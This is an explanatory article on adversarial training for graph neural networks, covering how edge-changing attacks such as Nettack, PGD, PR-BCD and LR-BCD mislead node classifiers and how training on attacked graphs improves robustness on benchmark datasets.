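# Adversarial training for graph neural networks: how many adversarial examples are needed and when the gains hold

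## What is a graph neural network, and how can changed edges fool it?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) connected by links (edges). Engineers use GNNs to detect fraud, find fake news in social networks and predict the properties of molecules. The links improve the predictions, but an attacker can tamper with them. In the first study of such tampering, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) found that changing a few edges or features was enough to make a GNN misclassify a chosen node. Adversarial training, one proposed remedy, trains the model on graphs altered to mislead it, so that later alterations do less harm.

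### From a citation network to a prediction

The usual example is a citation network, where each node is a scientific paper and each edge a citation. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignored the direction of the citations. Each paper has a class, such as its subject area, and features, which are a row of zeros and ones recording which words from a fixed dictionary it contains. Node classification means predicting the class of unlabelled nodes. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, together with the features and citations of all the papers.

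For a graph with n nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an n × n table with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The features fill a second matrix, X, with one row per node. Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), still serves as the standard undefended baseline. It stacks layers of this form:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

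Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node after layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, which keeps the node's own data in the sum. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains each node's number of edges, including the self-edge. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

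For each node, the layer adds the node's own row and its neighbours' rows with fixed weights, then passes the sum through a small trained transformation. The weight of neighbour j in the sum for node i is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two nodes' edge counts, so a neighbour with few edges counts for more. The layer weights false edges in the same way as true ones. After two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything up to two steps away.

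A node's neighbours help a great deal in predicting its class. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) reported that, over 100 random splits of Cora, a small citation network, a GCN averaged 81.5% accuracy and a neural network that used only the features averaged 58.2%. The gain comes from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. *Wiki-CS* (Mernyei and Cangea, 2020) found that almost two-thirds of the nodes in Cora and two similar networks have only neighbours of their own class. An obvious attack is to add an edge between nodes of different classes.

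### What one edge can do

Suppose each node has a single score. The model averages a node's score with those of its neighbours, and the sign of the average gives the class. A node with a score of +1 has two neighbours, also at +1, so the average is 1 and the class is positive. If an attacker adds an edge to a node at −4, the average becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25 and the class becomes negative, even though the attacker hasn't changed the node's own features.

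If a node has nine neighbours at +1, the same change only lowers its average to (10 − 4)/11 = 6/11, or about 0.55. The attacker would need to add three such edges to push the average below zero.

Trained models behave in much the same way. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) used six published attacks to change one edge per target in Cora after training. The GCN then misclassified between 26% and 32% of the target nodes it had previously classified correctly. Those figures depend on the choice of targets. Ngo and colleagues deliberately included nodes with many edges and nodes with few, as well as nodes that the model classified confidently and nodes it only just got right. On the nodes with the most edges, error rates stayed between 5% and 28% even without a defence. They conclude that earlier tests, which chose targets without regard to edge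 counts, made the attacks look stronger and GNNs more fragile than they are.

The attack also works better if the attacker chooses the right node to connect to the target. Günnemann's *Graph Neural Networks* reports that Nettack, the attack from the 2018 study, tends to link its target to nodes with few edges and dissimilar features. This fits how a GCN weights neighbours, since those with fewer edges count for more. On the citation network Cora-ML, with a budget of half the target's number of edges, Nettack could change the prediction for almost any node.

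### Why a graph is not an image

Much of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from images, where a barely visible change can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Little of this knowledge applies to graphs without extra work.

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it slightly, as they could brighten a pixel. They have to search through discrete changes instead. Cora has 2,708 nodes and so about 3.7 million pairs of nodes where the attacker could add or remove an edge. There are about 6.7 trillion ways to change two of these pairs. Practical attacks therefore approximate the search, mostly by letting edges take fractional values during it.

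The prediction for one node also depends on other nodes, whereas an image classifier handles each picture separately. An attacker who cannot change the target node directly may still affect its prediction through its neighbours, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another. The dependence can also help the defender, as it does for the node with nine neighbours, and Zügner and colleagues wrote that nobody could have foreseen which effect would be stronger.

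A small change is harder to define for a graph than for an image. People can compare two pictures at a glance, but they can't look at two drawings of a network with thousands of edges and tell whether the difference matters. Zügner and colleagues required the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of edges per node, which they checked with a statistical test. Most work only counts the changed edges, which is a crude measure because two changes matter little to a node with forty edges but can replace the whole neighbourhood of a node with two.

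### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. If $f_\theta$ is the trained model, G the clean graph and y the true labels, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G}), y\right)$$

where ℓ measures the error and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the perturbation set, that is, all the altered graphs that the attacker is allowed to choose from. A poisoning attack alters the data before training, so the weights θ themselves depend on the altered graph. This makes the search harder, because each candidate graph implies a new round of training. With Nettack and a single edge on Cora, Ngo and colleagues measured an error rate of 29.6% on the targets for evasion and 33.5% after they retrained the GCN on the altered graph. The adversarial training at issue here is a defence against evasion.

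A targeted attack aims at one node, or a few. A global attack tries to lower the accuracy on a large set of nodes, such as the whole test set, and it has to do so with one altered graph, while a targeted attacker can prepare a different graph for each victim. (Some papers call targeted attacks "local", which invites confusion with the local budgets below.)

The global budget ε limits the number of edge changes in the whole graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, define the allowed number as

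$$\Delta = \left\lfloor \varepsilon \sum_{u \in T} \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where T is the set of targeted nodes and $d_u$ the number of edges at node u. With 100 targeted nodes of four edges each and ε = 10%, the attacker may change 20 edges.

This rule lets the attacker make all 20 changes at a handful of nodes. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% allows hundreds of changes, while most nodes have fewer than three edges. Gosch and colleagues found that a notable number of the nodes flipped by a global attack had received more changes than they originally had edges. A local budget therefore caps the changes at each node. They mostly set it to half the node's edges, rounded down. In the averaging example, this allows one change at the node with two neighbours and four at the node with nine. The attacker could still flip both, since the first needs one change and the second needs three.

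Attacks also differ in how much they exploit knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defended model under test. For example, the defence Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with very different features. An attack built for an undefended GCN wastes much of its budget on edges that this filter removes, whereas an adaptive attack uses only edges that pass it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) wrote adaptive attacks for seven popular defences, and most of these defences did no better, or only marginally better, than an undefended GCN. *GPromptShield* (2026) likewise concludes that defences relying on one telltale property of false edges fail once the attacker avoids edges with that property.

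Ngo and colleagues, by contrast, report only marginal differences between adaptive and non-adaptive versions of one attack. But they did not build attacks around each defence's mechanism, so their result is only weak evidence against doing so.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly on the unaltered graph. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack of a stated kind and budget. Gosch and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 82.5% for an ordinarily trained GCN on Cora-ML. Under PR-BCD, a gradient attack limited only by a global budget, accuracy fell to 57.4% at ε = 10% and 38.0% at ε = 25%.

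Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and budget used to measure it. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack within that budget, because a stronger attack might have found a graph that causes more errors. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, since it counts only correct predictions that are guaranteed to stay the same under any change up to a stated size. The guarantee here is statistical.

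### Two learning settings

In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. Kipf and Welling used this setting, and it is also used in the common citation benchmarks. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are added to the graph only at test time, as new papers are added to a growing archive. For most of their datasets, Gosch and colleagues held back 10% of the nodes for testing, used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation, and kept the rest as unlabelled training nodes. They added the validation and test nodes only when they evaluated the model.

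Mujkanovic and colleagues match evasion attacks to inductive learning and poisoning attacks to transductive learning, where the model trains on the same graph that it must label. Early work on adversarial training for GNNs nevertheless tested evasion in the transductive setting, even though the model had already trained on the clean test graph.

### The datasets

Eight datasets recur in the experiments:

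- Cora: 2,708 scientific papers in seven classes, with 5,429 citation links.
- Cora-ML: another citation network, with an average of 5.68 edges per node.
- Citeseer: 3,327 papers in six classes, with 4,732 links, the sparsest of the group.
- PubMed: 19,717 papers on diabetes in three classes, with 44,338 links.
- WikiCS: 11,701 Wikipedia articles on computer science in ten classes. Hyperlinks are the edges, about 37 per article.
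- Squirrel: 5,201 Wikipedia pages in five classes, with 217,073 links. It is heterophilic, meaning that linked pages often differ in class.
- OGB-arXiv: 169,343 papers in 40 classes, with 1,166,243 citations.
- Amazon Photo: 7,650 products in eight classes. An edge joins products that the same customers bought, and the features record words from reviews.

Most of these graphs are small. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), the source of OGB-arXiv, gives small size as one of several reasons why the older datasets make poor benchmarks. Size also affects which attacks can be tested. Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three of their seven attacks on OGB-arXiv within a limit of 120 hours.

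Amazon Photo needs a different caution, because a model can ignore its edges and lose little accuracy. No attack on edges can change such a model's predictions. Shchur and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, got 91.2% accuracy from a GCN and 69.6% from a network that used only the node features, but *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) reports that careful tuning of the features-only network closes almost the whole gap.

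## How does adversarial training work on a graph?

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights until it makes few errors on the clean graph, whereas adversarial training adjusts them to limit errors on the worst graph that an attacker could produce within a budget. Attacks can only approximate that worst graph, so the training program repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the altered graphs.

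### The objective

Gosch and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\right)$$

The inner maximization is the evasion attack described above, applied to the training graph G. $f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i$ is the model's prediction for node i on the altered graph $\tilde{G}$, and $y_i$ is the node's true label. The sum covers only the m labelled nodes because the others have no $y_i$ for comparison. The maximization selects the altered graph with the largest total error, and the minimization searches for weights that keep that error small.

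Because the sum is inside the maximum, this is a global attack, and an edge change spent on one node isn't available for another.

The order of the two operations matters too. Here the weights come first and the attacker responds to them, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker goes first and the model then trains on the altered graph. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the two problems look alike but are not equivalent. If L stands for the sum above, then

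$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\tilde{G}} L(\theta,\tilde{G})\ \geq\ \max_{\tilde{G}}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\tilde{G})$$

On the left, one set of weights has to work for every graph in the perturbation set, while on the right, the model can fit new weights to whichever graph the attacker has chosen, which is never harder than fitting one set for all of them.

An exact solution would guarantee that no permitted change could push the error on the labelled nodes above the value found. A real attack may miss the most harmful graph, so it gives no such guarantee.

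### What the attacked graph teaches

In the averaging example, the attacked node has a score of +1, and its three neighbours, including the false one at −4, have a mean score of −2/3. A plain average over the four nodes gives the node's own score a weight of 1/4 and the neighbours' mean a weight of 3/4, so the result is 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25, which is the wrong class. If the node's own score and the neighbours' mean each have a weight of 1/2, the result is 1/2 − 1/3, or about +0.17, which is the right class.

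Suppose training can adjust the weight w on the node's own score. On the attacked graph the result is

$$w \cdot 1 + (1-w)\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{5w-2}{3}$$

This result rises with w and is positive once w exceeds 0.4, so adversarial training puts more weight on the node's own data. On the clean graph the result is 1 for every w, so this node has no effect on w in ordinary training.

The shift can reduce accuracy on the clean graph. Suppose a second node, also of the positive class, has misleading features that give it a score of −0.5, while its neighbours all score +1. Its result on the clean graph is 1 − 1.5w, which is positive only if w is below 2/3. Any w between 0.4 and 2/3 classifies both nodes correctly. If the attacker may add two false edges at −4 to the first node, w must exceed 0.6, which narrows the range. With three false edges, w must exceed 2/3, and no value works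 for both nodes. A larger budget in training can therefore force a choice between robust and clean accuracy.

A GCN cannot make this adjustment directly, because the edge counts fix its neighbour weights and training only changes the matrices $W^{(l)}$. Gosch and colleagues therefore chose models with learnable diffusion, which learn how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

### The training loop

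Gosch and colleagues approximate the objective by alternating between attacks and weight updates. The model processes the whole graph at once, so each epoch, or pass through the data, has one weight update.

1. **Warm up.** For the first ten epochs the model trains on the clean graph, which makes the later training more stable.
2. **Attack the current model.** Starting from the clean graph, the attack takes 20 gradient steps to find harmful edge changes within a global budget of ε = 20%. The attack is PR-BCD or its locally constrained relative, LR-BCD.
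3. **Update the weights.** The program holds the attacked graph $\tilde{G}_t$ fixed and takes one step that lowers the error on it, with learning rate α:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell\left(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(\tilde{G}_t),\, y\right)$$

4. **Attack the validation graph.** The same attack targets the validation nodes, now against the updated weights. If the error there is the lowest so far, the program saves the weights.
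5. **Repeat or stop.** The program returns to step 2 until 200 epochs have passed without an improvement, or until it reaches 3,000 epochs. The saved weights are the result.

Step 4 is needed because accuracy on a clean validation graph would favour the weights that do best when nobody attacks.

A full-length run includes about 2,990 attacks on the training graph, or nearly 60,000 attack steps, and the same number on the validation graph. For the final test, Gosch and colleagues used a more thorough search of at least 400 steps, so that a model couldn't pass merely by withstanding the short attack used in its training.

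Each attack in this loop starts from the clean graph, so the edge changes do not accumulate. Xu and colleagues' algorithm instead starts each attack from the previous attack's edge changes. They also ran 20 attack steps before each update and needed 1,000 updates, compared with 200 for ordinary training. They doubled the model's hidden units (the numbers it computes for each node between layers) from 16 to 32 to give it more capacity for the harder task.

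### Fresh examples and fixed ones

The loop makes a new attacked graph for every update and then discards it. Other methods generate adversarial examples once, add them to the data and retrain the model. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes adversarial training this way and reports results when adversarial examples make up between 0 and 10% of the data.

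Adding examples is straightforward if the dataset consists of many separate graphs. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, generated 15,000 artificial graphs and trained a model to tell whether each had one, two or three disconnected parts. An attacked graph can be added to such a dataset as one more training example, but it needs a label. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Deep Learning for Graphs* (2019), the altered graph takes the label of its closest match in the dataset. That label is reliably correct only if the alteration leaves the true answer unchanged. Adding a single edge between two parts turns a three-part graph into a two-part graph, so Dai and colleagues had to exclude such changes. They could do this because a simple traversal of the graph gives the correct count.

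In node classification, the whole dataset is usually one graph. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022) note in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* that changes made for training typically affect the entire dataset because the nodes are connected. "Adding adversarial examples" could mean adding false edges to the graph, adding an altered copy of the whole graph, or choosing some nodes to attack.

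*GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) samples two groups of nodes in each round, one to attack and one to leave clean. It alters the graph to mislead the current model on the first group, retrains the model on both groups and the labelled nodes, and then draws new groups. This is closer to a loop of attacking and retraining than to training on a fixed set of adversarial examples, because later rounds attack the retrained model.

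Fixed examples become less useful as the model changes. In the averaging example, a stored graph with the false edge to the −4 node adds little more to training once w is above 0.4. An attacker who saw the new weights would connect the false edge to a different node, and finding that node requires running the attack again. But fixed examples take less compute, because the attack runs once instead of thousands of times, and they allow attacks that are too slow to run inside the training loop.

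### Few labels and self-training

The standard split of Cora has 140 labelled nodes out of 2,708, about 5%. The objective above counts errors only at those nodes, so changing edges too far away to affect their predictions does not help an attack. Most of the graph may therefore never be attacked during training.

Wang and colleagues explain why this weakens the defence. A two-layer GCN passes information over two steps, but a test node may be four steps from the nearest labelled node. What the model learns from false edges around labelled nodes may then do little to protect the test node. Even within two steps, one node's influence on another decreases with distance.

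Self-training fills the gap by giving every node a label. It has three stages:

1. Train a first model $f_{\theta'}$ in the ordinary way on the clean graph and the m labelled nodes.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the remaining n − m nodes. These are called pseudo-labels.
3. Start a new model from random weights and train it on all n nodes, with true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

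To combine this with adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues run the attack-and-update loop in the third stage. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\right) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\right) \right\}$$

The first model produces the pseudo-labels on the clean graph G, and the new model learns to reproduce them on the attacked graph $\tilde{G}$. The attack can now increase the loss by changing edges anywhere in the graph. Wang and colleagues use a similar sum, with an extra factor that weights the pseudo-labels.

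The first model's mistakes become part of the second model's training data. If the first model is right on 81.5% of nodes, the average that Shchur and colleagues measured for a GCN on Cora, about 475 of the 2,568 pseudo-labels are wrong, and adversarial training teaches the second model to keep predicting those wrong labels too. If the labels already cover the whole training graph, as in OGB-arXiv, self-training adds nothing.

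Self-training also makes experiments harder to interpret. It can improve robustness without any attacked graphs, so a fair comparison must include a model self-trained only on clean graphs. In the transductive setting, the nodes that receive pseudo-labels include the test nodes.

### How the method developed

Dai and colleagues tried the earliest and simplest version in 2018. They expected training on attacked graphs to help, but instead deleted random edges at each training step, which took less computation. In a transductive setting where attacks could delete one edge within two hops of the target, accuracy under their gradient attack rose from 71.3% to 72.5% on Cora and from 63.0% to 63.9% on Citeseer, and stayed at 72.4% on PubMed.

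Random deletion does not select the edges that would do most harm, so it is not adversarial training in the min-max sense. It also does not train the model on added false edges. Wang and colleagues found it the weakest of the defences they compared, and they attributed this to attackers gaining more from adding edges than from deleting them.

In 2019 Xu and colleagues replaced random deletions with gradient attacks that could add or delete edges. They relaxed each possible edge change to a value between 0 and 1 and searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which brings the result back within the budget after each gradient step. With a budget of 5% of the edges in both training and testing, adversarial training cut the error rate under their attack from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. Errors on the clean graphs hardly changed. This was again a transductive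 test, and Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the gain to self-training.

Another line of work alters node features instead of edges. In *Graph Adversarial Training*, Feng, He and colleagues (2019) argued that the published edge attacks would take too much memory during training because they produced a separate altered graph for every target node. Their method adds a small change to each node's features, chosen to make the node's prediction differ as much as possible from its neighbours' predictions, and then trains the model to reduce this difference. The method needs no labels for this step because it compares only predictions, and it recomputes the feature changes as the model's weights change. A later method, FLAG, also trains on gradient-based feature changes.

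Features are continuous in these methods, so the search through discrete edge changes disappears. The same is true of the numbers inside the model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, describe an earlier method, LAT-GCN, that perturbs only the first hidden layer, and propose perturbing every one. They argue that this covers the other approaches. Leaving out the normalisation and the non-linear function, a layer computes AXW, and a change $\Delta_A$ to the edges gives

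$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW$$

The second term is a change to the layer's output, and changes to features or weights can be written in the same form. But many changes to a hidden layer don't match any set of edges that an attacker could add or delete, so training may prepare the model for attacks that cannot occur.

Edge attacks have also been developed for graph transformers, newer models that adapt the attention mechanism of language models to graphs. Graph transformers contain components that gradients cannot pass through. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) replaces these components with smooth approximations, builds adaptive attacks for five designs and reuses the attacks for adversarial training.

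### Four meanings of "more adversarial training"

Papers vary at least four different quantities under this description, and a result about one says little about the others. The two versions of the loop described above compare as follows:

| Quantity | Xu and colleagues | Gosch and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial share of the training data | 100% | 100% after ten clean epochs |
| Attacked training graphs seen | 1,000 | up to about 2,990 |
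| Edges changed per graph | up to 5% at first, later up to 20% | up to 20% |
| Attack steps per graph | 20 | 20 |

The **adversarial share** is the proportion of training examples that have been attacked. It determines how much the attacked data counts relative to the clean data. The idea comes from work on images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32 and settled on 16. Wang and colleagues varied a similar mix for graphs, training on 100 or 200 attacked nodes alongside 100 to 400 clean ones.

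The **number of attacked graphs used in training** increases with the number of weight updates, so a model trained on more attacked graphs has also been trained for longer. An experiment has to separate these two effects before it can attribute any gain to the attacked graphs.

The number of **edges changed per graph** determines the size of the perturbation set. Raising this number changes the problem, as in the averaging example, where a third false edge left no weight that suited both nodes. Readers can easily confuse it with the adversarial share because both appear as percentages. On Cora, "10%" could mean that one training example in ten is adversarial, or that every training graph has about 540 changed edges.

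The number of **attack steps per graph** determines how thoroughly the attacker searches a perturbation set of fixed size. With more steps, the attacker can find a more harmful set of edge changes within the same limit on changes, which brings training closer to the maximum in the objective. Each step also adds computation because it requires a gradient through the whole model.

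## How are attacked graphs generated, and what do they cost?

Because an attacker can't try every possible set of edge changes, gradient attacks allow partial changes, such as three-tenths of an edge, and round them to whole edges at the end. The three attacks that matter most for adversarial training, PGD, PR-BCD and LR-BCD, work this way. They differ in how many pairs of nodes they consider at once and which budgets they enforce. These differences determine whether adversarial training is possible on a large graph.

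### Partial edges

Let P be an n × n table with a 1 for each pair of nodes that the attacker changes and a 0 everywhere else. Gosch and colleagues write the altered graph as

$$\tilde{A} = A + (\mathbb{1} - 2A) \odot P$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is a table of ones and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. For a pair without an edge, the bracket equals 1, so a 1 in P adds an edge. For a pair with an edge, the bracket equals −1, so a 1 in P removes it.

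The relaxation lets each entry of P take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 creates an edge of weight 0.3 between two unconnected nodes, or weakens an existing edge to 0.7. A GCN can process such a graph because it only multiplies and adds the entries of the adjacency matrix. The model's error then has a gradient with respect to P, and this gradient estimates how fast the error would rise as each entry grows. One backward pass gives this estimate for every pair of nodes, whereas testing each pair in Cora separately would take about 3.7 million runs of the model.

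In the averaging example, the target and its two neighbours all have a score of +1. If the attacker adds a fraction p of an edge to the node at −4, the weighted average becomes (3 − 4p)/(3 + p), which falls at a rate of 5/3 at p = 0. For an edge to a node at −1, the average is (3 − p)/(3 + p), which falls at a rate of 2/3. The gradient therefore ranks the two candidates correctly, but it is less accurate for the size of the effect. A steady fall of 5/3 would take the average from 1 to −0.67, but the complete edge takes it to −0.25. The slope changes as p grows and as the attacker makes changes elsewhere, so the attacks take many steps and compute a new gradient each time.

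### PGD: every pair at once

The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Xu and colleagues keeps one value for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in the graph. It has four stages:

1. **Gradient step.** Each value moves in the direction that raises the model's error. The step size shrinks with the square root of the step number.
2. **Projection.** The new values may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, or add up to more than the global budget Δ. The projection replaces them with the nearest set of values that satisfies both limits.
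3. **Repetition.** The attack repeats these two stages, 20 times per attacked graph in Xu and colleagues' adversarial training.
4. **Sampling.** The attack treats each value as the probability of changing that pair and draws 20 random graphs. It discards those that exceed the budget and keeps the one that causes the most errors.

If a is the list of values after the gradient step, the projection is

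$$\Pi(a) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(a - \mu)$$

where clip turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. If the clipped values already fit the budget, μ is 0. Otherwise μ is the number that makes them add up to exactly Δ. The attack finds μ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that must contain it. If the values in a lie between 0 and 1, 18 halvings fix μ to within 0.00001.

To keep the total within the budget, the projection subtracts the same μ from every candidate's value. A value therefore grows only if the gradient raises it by more than μ, and the rest shrink towards zero.

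The projection keeps the number of changes within the budget only on average, so the attack has to check each sample it draws. Suppose the global budget is two changes, and the graph includes nodes a, b, c and d. After a gradient step, the pair ab has a value of 0.9, ac has 0.8 and cd has 0.4. These add up to 2.1, so the projection subtracts about 0.033 from each, leaving about 0.87, 0.77 and 0.37. If the attack samples at this point, it is most likely to draw ab and ac, with a probability of 42%, but it has a 24% chance of drawing all three pairs and exceeding the budget.

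Using gradients makes an attack much more harmful. In Xu and colleagues' 2019 transductive tests, an undefended GCN misclassified 18.2% of the test nodes on the clean Cora graph. DICE, a heuristic that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, raised the error to only 18.9% by changing 5% of the edges. With the same budget, a greedy attack raised it to 25.2% and PGD to 28.0%.

The result also depends on how the attack measures error. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising after the model has misclassified a node, so an attack can spend part of its budget on nodes that it has already won. Gosch and colleagues instead use a tanh margin loss, both for the attack and for training. For each node it is

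$$\ell = \tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\right)$$

where $z_y$ is the model's score for the true class and $z_c$ its score for another class. The function is steep near zero and flat at both ends. An attack therefore gains most from nodes near the boundary between two classes, and little from those that are securely right or already wrong.

### Why PGD fails on large graphs

OGB-arXiv has 169,343 nodes, so the number of pairs is

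$$\frac{169{,}343 \times 169{,}342}{2} = 14{,}338{,}441{,}153$$

The graph has 1,166,243 edges, or about one for every 12,300 pairs of nodes. Ordinary training stores only the edges, but PGD needs a value for every pair.

OGB-arXiv has 169,343 nodes, so a full 169,343 × 169,343 table of four-byte numbers takes about 115 GB. PGD needs several tables of this size, including the values, their gradients, the altered adjacency matrix and the intermediate results for the backward pass. Twenty would take 2.3 terabytes. Gosch and colleagues likewise estimate that Xu and colleagues' adversarial training would need multiple terabytes on this graph. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PGD on it with 44 GB graphics processors (GPUs).

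More hardware helps only a little because memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a graph with ten times as many nodes needs a hundred times the memory.

### PR-BCD: random blocks of pairs

Almost all of PGD's values end up at zero. With a budget of 10% on OGB-arXiv, an attack can change at most about 117,000 of the 14.3 billion pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which stores values for only a limited number of pairs at a time, called a block. If b is the size of the block, each step runs as follows:

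1. **Fill the block.** The attack draws b random pairs and treats every other entry of P as zero.
2. **Take a gradient step** on the pairs in the block:

$$S_t = P_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1} \nabla \ell(P_{t-1})$$

3. **Project** $S_t$ back into the global budget, as in PGD, which gives $P_t$.
4. **Renew the block.** Pairs with high values stay. The attack replaces those at zero with new random pairs, and always replaces at least the lower half of the block.

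*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) compares this renewal to survival of the fittest. At the end, the attack samples several whole graphs and returns the most harmful one, as PGD does.

The memory for the candidates is now proportional to b instead of n². To test their models, Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 500,000 pairs on the smaller datasets and 3 million on OGB-arXiv. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) notes that PR-BCD has attacked graphs of up to 100 million nodes, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ node pairs.

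On a large graph, the attack never samples most of the node pairs. On Cora, which is small, a block of 500,000 holds about 14% of the pairs. At least half the block changes after each step, so a 20-step attack draws more than 5 million candidates, including repeats, which is more than Cora's total number of pairs. On OGB-arXiv, 20 steps with blocks of 3 million reach at most 60 million pairs, or 0.4% of the total. Even a 400-step search reaches no more than 8.4%.

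An attack can still work well without searching every pair of nodes, probably because many false edges do similar harm. For example, an attacker who wants to link a paper to one from a different field may have thousands to choose from. On OGB-arXiv, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Cosine-GCN, a defence similar to Jaccard-GCN, using blocks of 1 million pairs. They renewed the block for 200 steps and then kept the best one for another 50, so the attack covered at most 1.4% of all pairs. Under this attack, the defence did slightly worse than an undefended GCN.

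Neither PGD nor PR-BCD is consistently stronger on small graphs, where both attacks can run. When Ngo and colleagues changed one edge per target after training, PGD made a GCN misclassify 29.3% of the targets on Cora and PR-BCD 32.1%. On PubMed, the figures were 34.1% for PGD and 29.6% for PR-BCD.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* found that block size affects attack strength more on larger graphs, and that extra steps can make up for a small block. Adversarial training uses few steps per attack because it has to repeat the attack so often. A 20-step attack therefore searches OGB-arXiv much less thoroughly than Cora, even with the same budget ε.

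The same work proposes a greedy variant, GR-BCD, which changes the pairs with the largest gradients in each block until it has used up the budget. GR-BCD's block can be smaller than the budget, so it can run with even less memory than PR-BCD, whose block has to hold all the changes at once.

### LR-BCD: a budget for every node

PR-BCD may still use its whole budget on a few nodes. Adding a local budget for each node makes the projection much harder, because each edge change counts toward the budgets of two nodes, so no single number μ can satisfy all the limits. LR-BCD, Gosch and colleagues' locally constrained version, therefore keeps the blocks and gradient steps but replaces the projection.

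They treat the choice of changes as a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Here there is one limit for the whole graph and another for each node. If S contains the values after the gradient step and C the share of each change that the attack accepts, the problem is

$$\max_{C \in [0,1]^{n \times n}} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} P'_{ij} \leq \Delta, \quad \sum_{j} P'_{ij} \leq \Delta_i \ \text{ for every node } i$$

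where $P' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(S) \odot C$ and $\Delta_i$ is the local budget of node i. LR-BCD solves this approximately. It sorts the candidates from the highest value to the lowest and accepts each one that still fits the global budget and the local budgets of both its nodes.

Suppose each of the four nodes in the example has a local budget of one change, and the attack is choosing its final edges, so each accepted pair counts as one full change:

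| Candidate | Value | Global budget left | Local budgets left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 0.9 | 2 | a: 1, b: 1 | accept |
| ac | 0.8 | 1 | a: 0, c: 1 | reject |
| cd | 0.4 | 1 | c: 1, d: 1 | accept |

With only a global budget, the attack would change edges ab and ac, which both connect to node a. With local budgets, it changes ab and cd instead, so no node has more than one altered edge. The total value falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

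During the search, the attack applies the same rule to the fractional values. Accepting ab uses 0.9 of the local budget at a, and the remaining 0.1 is too little for ac, which needs 0.8. The projected values are 0.9 for ab, 0 for ac and 0.4 for cd.

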